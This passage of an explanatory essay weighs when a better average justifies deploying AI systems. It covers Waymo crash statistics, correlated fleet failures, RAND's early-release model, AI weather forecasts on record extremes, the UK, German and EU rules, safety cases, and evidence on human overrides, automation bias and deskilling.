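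Without the comparison with newer cars, good brakes and sensors that any new car has might explain Waymo's lead. The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, but its results agree with those from police records, which have different weaknesses.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low". The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If we remove those deaths and assume that sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, the human rate falls to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would then need to drive about 470 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million.

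Waymo replies that a comparison with the average driver shows how its cars change the safety of the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It has tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Teoh and colleagues regard both kinds of comparison as legitimate. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis will mostly care about the average driver, but a sober passenger choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi has good reason to want the stricter comparison.

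Many of Waymo's cars are empty, which makes their crashes less likely to injure anyone, but this can't explain most of the difference in injury crashes. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody in it. Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not the car has passengers, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars are also a real safety benefit, unless they add a lot of traffic.

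Analysts also point out that Waymo's cars stay on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for this, because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. Time of day, though, probably puts Waymo at a disadvantage in the comparison, because a larger share of its crashes happened in the dark and driving late at night is generally riskier.

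### Are there enough miles to compare deaths?

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. A man also died in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. Police say another car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

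A fair benchmark for Waymo's fatal crashes counts every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, which the national death rate doesn't. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate spreads that death over both cars' miles, whereas a count of Waymo's fatal crashes assigns the whole death to the Waymo. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in only one, the difference would be statistically significant, but with two it would fall just short of significance.

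This calculation is rough because the IIHS rate comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it doesn't rule out a rare kind of failure that kills people without adding much to the injury count. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 20 years to reach the 5 billion miles that might be enough to detect a 20% difference, although its fleet is growing fast.

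### Failures that hardly affect the average

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place. In one crash, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it wasn't approved to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The review relied on Waymo's own crash reports, but they were detailed enough to include cases that reflect badly on the company.

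Some mistakes recur across a fleet of driverless cars. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a June 2026 recall after several Waymos drove past ramp closures into construction sites. If one Waymo misses a closed ramp, others with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at a similar ramp, whereas one person's mistake reveals little about other drivers. Closed ramps are rare enough that such mistakes would barely change the number of crashes per million miles.

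Many cars can also fail at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026, cars from the Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Waymo's crash figures include any collision between another vehicle and one of its stopped cars, but not the delay to an ambulance stuck behind one.

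People can also cause failures on purpose. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A human driver would get out and remove the cone. Unlike the attack on KataGo, this required no copy of the software or practice games, and anyone who heard about it could repeat it. Understanding AI also describes an SUV driver who cut in front of a Waymo and then reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. The past crash rate can't predict how often people will do such things, because that depends on how many of them want to.

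### Ten thousand copies of one driver

Correlated failures can be much worse than the same number of independent failures. Suppose each of 10,000 human drivers independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day. On average, one driver a day blocks a road, and a tow truck can deal with it.

Now suppose that 10,000 driverless cars share a flaw. They all stop during an unusual event, such as a particular kind of power cut, that happens on one day in 10,000. Each car still has a 1-in-10,000 chance of blocking a road on any given day, so the average is the same.

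| | 10,000 separate drivers | 10,000 copies with one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average blocked roads per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more on a given day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a year with none | Practically zero | 96% |
| Blocked roads on the worst day | A handful | 10,000 |

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. For N cars that each fail with probability p, the variance of the daily number of failures is

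N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars. It is 0 for the separate drivers and 1 for the copies. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance about 100 times as large, so the typical swing around the average is ten times as large.

Correlation also undermines the rule of three. After a year without a blocked road, the driverless fleet has completed 3.65 million car-days. If we treated these as independent trials, the rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 1.2 million. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, more than 100 times higher, yet the fleet had a 96% chance of a year without a blocked road. It had only 365 chances to meet the event that triggers the flaw, so the correct limit is 3/365, or about one day in 120. Adding cars in the same city wouldn't lower this limit, but driving in more cities with separate power supplies would.

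Human failures can be correlated too, for example when ice covers a city's roads, but people react in different ways, and some stay at home. A major advantage of shared software is that once engineers find a flaw, they can correct it in every car, whereas one driver's lesson from a crash does little for anyone else. A company can also send each update to a few cars first and wait before sending it to the rest. This limits the damage from a new flaw, but not from one that every car already has.

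## When is a better average enough to justify deployment?

More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, each year spent waiting for better ones means more deaths, even though the cars would kill some people themselves. The deaths caused by delay are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who would have lived if robotaxis had arrived a year earlier, while news reports name the pedestrian a robotaxi hits.

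### RAND's comparison of early and late release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves's 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares road deaths if driverless cars are allowed once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if they are held back until they are 75% or 90% safer. Their model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), lets the user choose how fast people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, how much extra traffic they create, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already have. From these assumptions, the model calculates deaths each year with and without driverless cars.

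RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term under nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

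A rough version of the model shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year are

deaths without the cars × the cars' share of miles × the reduction in deaths per mile.

Suppose deaths without the cars stay at 37,000 a year, and the cars' share and safety rise steadily between the dates in the table. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000, nearly the same ratio as RAND's. But only about 53,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still improving. Early release helps mainly because many more people are using the cars by the time they are nearly perfect.

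The benefit therefore depends heavily on adoption. If cars released in 2035 could immediately reach the share of traffic that early release would have given them, waiting until then would lead to 53,000 more deaths, compared with the difference of 380,000 between the two scenarios.

### How RAND's assumptions have fared

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) of MIT predicted that widespread deployment would take at least another decade, and longer in rural areas and places with cold winters. The prediction looks sound so far. Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, Waymo accounts for less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

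Waymo's cars have proved safer, at least on city streets, than the cars in RAND's early-release scenario. They have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 10% fewer in the scenario. This advantage has held up as the fleet has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) reported an 80% reduction when the cars had driven nearly 100 million miles, about a third of the current total.

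RAND found that waiting would lead to few additional deaths only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which it judged implausible. Waymo's cars have improved greatly without widespread deployment, although it took more than 15 years and a lot of driving on public roads. This weakens the case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer, because a company seems able to learn enough from a small service.

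The case for expanding a service is stronger when it is already much safer than human drivers. If cars with an 80% lower death rate took over 1% of US driving, they would save about 300 lives a year. Waymo's record is still too short to establish a reduction of that size in deaths, but a city that waits for certainty risks deaths that the cars could have prevented.

Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cost more lives than anything else. The Cruise crash of 2023 ended that company's driverless service, though not its competitors'. (Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, another driverless-vehicle company. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.)

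### What else has to be true

A better average is enough by itself only under certain conditions:

- The cases in use resemble those in the test, both in kind and in how often they occur.
- Nobody gains by choosing the inputs.
- Each error does limited harm, and people can find and correct a fault before the harm adds up.
- Failures are mostly independent of one another.
- The harm does not fall mainly on one group.

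The last condition is easy to miss because total harm can fall while some people become worse off. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and driverless cars would kill 40 occupants and 20 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but cyclists would face twice the risk and get none of the convenience. A city could reasonably refuse to allow the cars, or insist that the company fix the problem first. Waymo (2026) is reassuring on this point, reporting 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

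Few systems fully meet every condition, but an operator can often compensate, for example by limiting the size of a fleet until it has operated through a winter, or by keeping a human reader for one type of scan. Such measures give up much less of the system's benefit than keeping all of it out of use.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The system's average behaviour matters instead, over a period long enough for people to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do lasting damage before anyone can respond. Christiano drew this distinction to isolate the research problem of finding a good training objective, but it also helps with decisions about deployment.

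Suppose a system makes n decisions a day, a new flaw spoils a share q of them, each error costs h, and people need T days to find and fix the flaw. The flaw then costs

n × q × T × h

before they correct it. A spam filter that handles 10,000 messages a day and misfiles 1% of them for a week will misfile 700, and the recipients can recover most of those. A system that controls the floodgates of a dam might make only one decision a month, but if a single wrong opening can drown a village, retraining comes too late.

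When the stakes are low, it also matters less whether the test resembled real use. If the incoming cases change, the system does badly for a while and people retrain it on the new ones. If mistakes would do serious harm, people have to find the system's weaknesses before they deploy it.

Driving has some features of both low-stakes and high-stakes work. Any crash can kill someone, so the stakes are never low for the people involved. But one car's mistake has little effect on a city's death toll, and the company can correct the software after the first few mistakes. Even if no single turn or stop is high-stakes for the city, sending an update to ten thousand cars overnight is a high-stakes decision.

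### Do AI weather models fail when it matters most?

Weather forecasting is a good test of whether a better average carries over to rare cases, because forecasters record the outcome every day. Traditional forecasts simulate the atmosphere using physics equations. AI models instead learn from decades of past weather, mainly ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physical model.

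*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with HRES, the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land outside Antarctica in 2020, two of the three main AI models beat HRES on temperature at most forecast ranges, and all three beat it on wind. But when the weather broke the local 1979–2017 record for that month, HRES did better than every AI model on record heat, cold and wind at almost all ranges.

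The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models had a soft limit near the most extreme values in their training data. Heat records made up about one in 1,100 of the land forecasts, so even large errors on them hardly changed the average.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison between the AI models and HRES was unfair. Developers train AI models of this kind to minimise squared error, so the models predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them.

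One forecast can be better than another on average but worse on the hottest days, even when both contain exactly the same information. Suppose temperatures in some place typically vary by 5 degrees around normal, and a raw forecast is typically off by 3 degrees in either direction. The best way to reduce the squared error is to shrink every forecast towards normal, multiplying its distance from normal by 25/(25 + 9), or about 0.74. This reduces the typical error over all days from 3 degrees to 2.6. But on a day 15 degrees hotter than normal, the shrunk forecast will on average predict only 11 degrees above normal, and its typical error is 4.5 degrees, compared with 3 for the raw forecast.

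Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts from which users can calculate probabilities. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based one, using temperatures over land in 2022. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

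The result depends partly on which data are treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and the European Centre's operational data about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, the AI ensembles lost some of the comparisons on record heat. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles won again, but about half of the stations' records were still hotter than any forecast in those ensembles.

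The newer study is better evidence for an agency that issues warnings based on probabilities, but it covers only one year and only temperature. For tropical cyclones, the results are mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference data. An official deciding which stretch of coast to evacuate should probably prefer the AI forecast, but one deciding whether a shelter's roof will hold has reason to consult both forecasts.

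Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel. They note that the AI models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so a second AI model would be a poorer backup than a physics-based one. Since AI forecasts cost very little to run, an agency can benefit from their better average performance and keep the physics-based model as a check.

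### What the law asks for

The report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) would allow automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. On this reading, a better average is necessary for approval but may not be enough. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, summarises the finding more strongly, describing automated driving as an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents, which would create a duty to go ahead. The commission's rules are closer to the first reading. They also forbid sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk, so a better average doesn't settle how to treat the cyclists in the example above.

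The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer than they would be without the vehicles. The human average includes drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a fleet only slightly better than that average would meet the second aim but probably not the first. British courts use a similar standard in dangerous driving cases, where they judge how someone drove on a particular occasion. A car with an excellent average could still do something no careful driver would do, such as driving past a barrier into a construction site.

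The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems without comparing them to people. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against manipulation, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, including by disregarding its output, overriding it or stopping it. Under these rules, high accuracy can't make up for poor robustness. A system like KataGo, which has a superb average but a weakness that amateurs can exploit, would have trouble meeting Article 15 if it did high-risk work.

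These duties will apply from December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, after lawmakers postponed them. Cars mostly come under separate EU vehicle rules. The Act doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate", so developers and regulators have to decide how much accuracy or robustness is enough for a given use.

### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to make that decision. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and operators of nuclear plants and railways use them too.

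A safety case starts with a claim, such as "these taxis are at least as safe as careful human drivers on dry streets in this city". The developer divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives evidence for each. Crash rates might support the claim about ordinary driving. The claim that nobody can easily manipulate the cars needs different evidence, such as the results of attacks by hired testers. To show that a faulty update can't disable the whole fleet, the developer might describe how it releases software to a few cars first. Readers can then see whether any of the smaller claims lacks evidence, which they couldn't tell from a single average.

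Waymo says it reviews its system against a set of acceptance criteria before putting it on public roads. Crash data accumulate only after release, so such a review has to rely largely on simulation, closed-course tests and driving with a person at the wheel.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had missed the danger, in part because those who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record of service was safe anyway. The obvious remedy is an independent reviewer with the time and authority to search for mistakes. The company also needs to revise the case whenever the software or the setting changes.

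### How much safer does the public want machines to be?

People generally want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In a survey published in 2019, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some respondents judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the current level.

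Measured by injury crashes, Waymo already meets the lower demand, since its cars have 82% fewer and so are about 5.6 times as safe. Nobody could show in any reasonable time that a fleet met the higher demand, a death rate a hundred times lower than 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at Waymo's present pace.

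Part of the demand that self-driving cars be much safer than human drivers comes from people overestimating their own driving. In three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced the demand to a general distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Most people can't be much better than the typical driver, and those who wrongly think they are will turn down a car that would make them safer.

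There are good reasons to want self-driving cars to beat the average human driver by a margin. A measured lead of 10% could easily come from a flawed benchmark or easier roads, while a lead of 80% would survive most such errors. Many cars can also fail at once in ways that the past record doesn't reveal. Pedestrians never agreed to take part in an experiment, so they can fairly ask for cars that are safer than human drivers, not just equally safe. And some people drive so carefully that switching to a car only slightly safer than the average driver would increase their risk.

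The required margin should depend on the stakes. Requiring cars to be four or five times as safe makes sense before a city allows thousands of them onto its streets, particularly now that one company has shown this is possible for injury crashes. It makes less sense for a trial of 50 cars, which can do little total harm and produces the evidence people are asking for. Kalra and Groves reached a similar view despite their results. In a passage that Canadian Underwriter quotes, they suggest that allowing cars just better than the average driver may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that a requirement somewhere in between may save the most lives.

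## When should a human overrule a system that is more accurate on average?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a patient would recover. Either an expert studied the case and made a judgment, or a clerk put a few facts into a formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the experts. His 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a later review of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the experts.

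Those formulas were far simpler than modern AI systems. Their main advantage was consistency. A formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, while an expert may weigh it differently when tired or after a bad experience with a similar case. Experts also often don't learn how their predictions turned out.

In a 1989 review of the evidence, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who were given a formula's answer and allowed to overrule it generally did worse than if they had just followed it. The experts saw too many exceptions, so their changes introduced more errors than they corrected.

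### The broken leg

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, anyone sensible would ignore the formula.

A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home, but too rare for the formula to take into account. Most reasons for overruling a system are weaker. The professor may look tired, for example, but it's hard to know how much that matters. Sometimes the system's answer already reflects the information, as when the New York hip-fracture scores already accounted for falls.

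*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies how well bail judges in a large US city recognise real exceptions. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence before trial and recommends release or detention, but the judge makes the final decision. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the paper estimates it by comparing stricter and more lenient judges, who receive cases more or less at random. It then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge doesn't look worse just for being lenient.

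On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, and 90% did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10% beat it.

The better judges overruled the algorithm at least as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent offence while on release.

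A court that records overrides and their outcomes could give its best judges more freedom to override. It couldn't pick them by seniority, because the better judges had about as much experience as the others.

### How often is the AI wrong when a person disagrees?

Suppose an AI system and a doctor each decide whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The AI is wrong on 2% of X-rays and the doctor on 5%, and their errors are independent. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. In 10,000 X-rays, we would expect

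- 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 190 in which only the AI is wrong,
- 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 490 in which only the doctor is wrong, and
- 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 in which both are wrong.

The AI is wrong in 190 of the 680 disagreements, or 28%. If the doctor overrules it every time they disagree, the error rate rises from the AI's 2% to the doctor's 5%.

For an AI with error rate a and a human with error rate h, the AI's share of the mistakes in their disagreements is

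a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)).

This is more than half only when a is greater than h. Always siding with the human therefore improves accuracy only in the kinds of cases where the AI makes more mistakes than the human.

An AI with the better average can still do badly on some kinds of cases, such as the abnormal bones that the Adelaide hip-fracture system often misread. If the AI errs on half of such cases and the doctor's error rate stays at 5%, the AI is wrong in 95% of their disagreements. If the doctor also finds these cases harder and errs on 20%, the AI is wrong in 80% of disagreements, which is still a good reason to side with the doctor.

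Suppose 150 of the 10,000 X-rays show abnormal bones. The AI makes 75 of its 200 errors on those and 125 on the rest, while the doctor misreads 5% of each group.

| Policy | Errors | Readings by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 200 | 0 |
| Always follow the doctor | 500 | 10,000 |
| Follow the doctor on abnormal bones and the AI on the rest | About 133 | 150 |
| A second doctor settles every disagreement | 44 | 10,680 |

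If staff know where the AI fails, they can remove a third of its errors with very little work by sending those X-rays to the doctor. Their selection doesn't have to be precise. Each abnormal X-ray sent to the doctor avoids 0.45 errors on average, and each ordinary one adds about 0.037, so the policy still helps if staff send up to 12 ordinary X-rays for every abnormal one.

The last policy in the table leads to the fewest errors because a second doctor reviews each disagreement, rather than the first doctor's answer being accepted automatically. It also takes the most work, and the figure of 44 holds only if the second doctor doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

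Without a second opinion or a known weak spot in the AI, the doctor has to decide each disagreement alone. The AI is right in 490 of these disagreements and the doctor in 190, so overruling helps only if the doctor is at least 2.6 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2%, the doctor would have to be 26 times as likely. A fact as decisive as a broken leg could still justify an override, but a vague doubt probably couldn't.

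### When people and AI make the same mistakes

People and AI often find the same cases hard, such as a blurred X-ray. The next table keeps the error rates at 2% and 5% but varies how many of the AI's errors the doctor also makes.

| In 10,000 X-rays | Independent errors | Doctor shares half of the AI's errors | Doctor shares all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is wrong | 190 | 100 | 0 |
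| Only the doctor is wrong | 490 | 400 | 300 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| AI's share of the mistakes in disagreements | 28% | 20% | 0% |

If the doctor makes every error the AI makes, the doctor is wrong whenever they disagree, so the doctor's check can't catch any of the AI's errors. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 200 of the 9,700 answers they agree on are wrong, compared with 10 of 9,320 when their errors are independent.

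A checker who makes different mistakes from the AI can be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out. The study combined separate diagnoses, which differs from showing a doctor the AI's answer and asking for a decision.

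### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual results vary, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

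In experiments where people were better than the AI to begin with, teams of people and AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, as a superhuman system is by definition, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

The first two rows below come from an experiment in their analysis that used the same design for both tasks. The third gives median scores for diagnostic reasoning from a trial with 50 doctors that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

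| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Diagnosing difficult written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

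The effort needed to check an answer may also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a radiologist can check a suspicious spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. That could explain why AI help works well in mammography but barely improved the doctors' scores on written cases, though the trial didn't test this explanation.

The pattern has continued with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all new since the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies also test the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and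 the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The newer results don't support the idea that teams were catching up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of that.

An AI is likely to fail on unfamiliar cases, so a human checker might help most there, but only if the checker handles these cases better than the AI does and can recognize them. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone, even on cases unlike its training data.

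Teams did better in the 2026 analysis when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. But the result is consistent with the calculation above, in which the doctor reads the abnormal hips and leaves the rest to the AI.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. It makes people repeat the AI's mistakes, including in cases they would have got right by themselves.

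*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic, because real products make far fewer errors and the participants knew no patient would suffer. Rarer errors could make the problem worse, though, since people would have less reason to stay alert.

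An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In a small study, ten British mammogram readers working without an AI's output found 71% of the cancers the AI had missed, but they found only 39% when they had the output.

Training may not prevent this. In another trial, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, yet those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped. The problem is also not specific to AI, since doctors in a different experiment did about as badly when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert.

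Relying on a better system is often sensible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved 223 health professionals' chances of making the right decision, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. If the advice is right 98% of the time, a doctor who always follows it will make fewer mistakes than one who never does, but the hospital can't count that doctor's agreement as a second check, because the doctor also agrees when the advice is wrong.

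The simplest remedy is for people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. This keeps the two judgments separate but gives up most of the time savings. A hospital could do it for a random sample of cases and for the types of cases where an audit has found weaknesses.

### Do people lose the skill to step in?

A person can take over from a failing system only if they can still do the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after.

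A drop that large would matter, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed in those six months. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urging caution about blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in how well they detected adenomas without AI. The doctors who had detected the most adenomas beforehand improved.

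There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a set of fraction problems, let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant, and then gave everyone three more problems without AI. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, people who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. The unassisted group had had more practice by then, so the gap may be due more to AI users not gaining skill than to their losing it.

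*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a similar trial by the AI company Anthropic with 52 software engineers. Those who used an AI assistant for a coding task scored 50% on a later quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the rest, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors. This is worrying for oversight, because finding errors is a large part of checking an AI's code.

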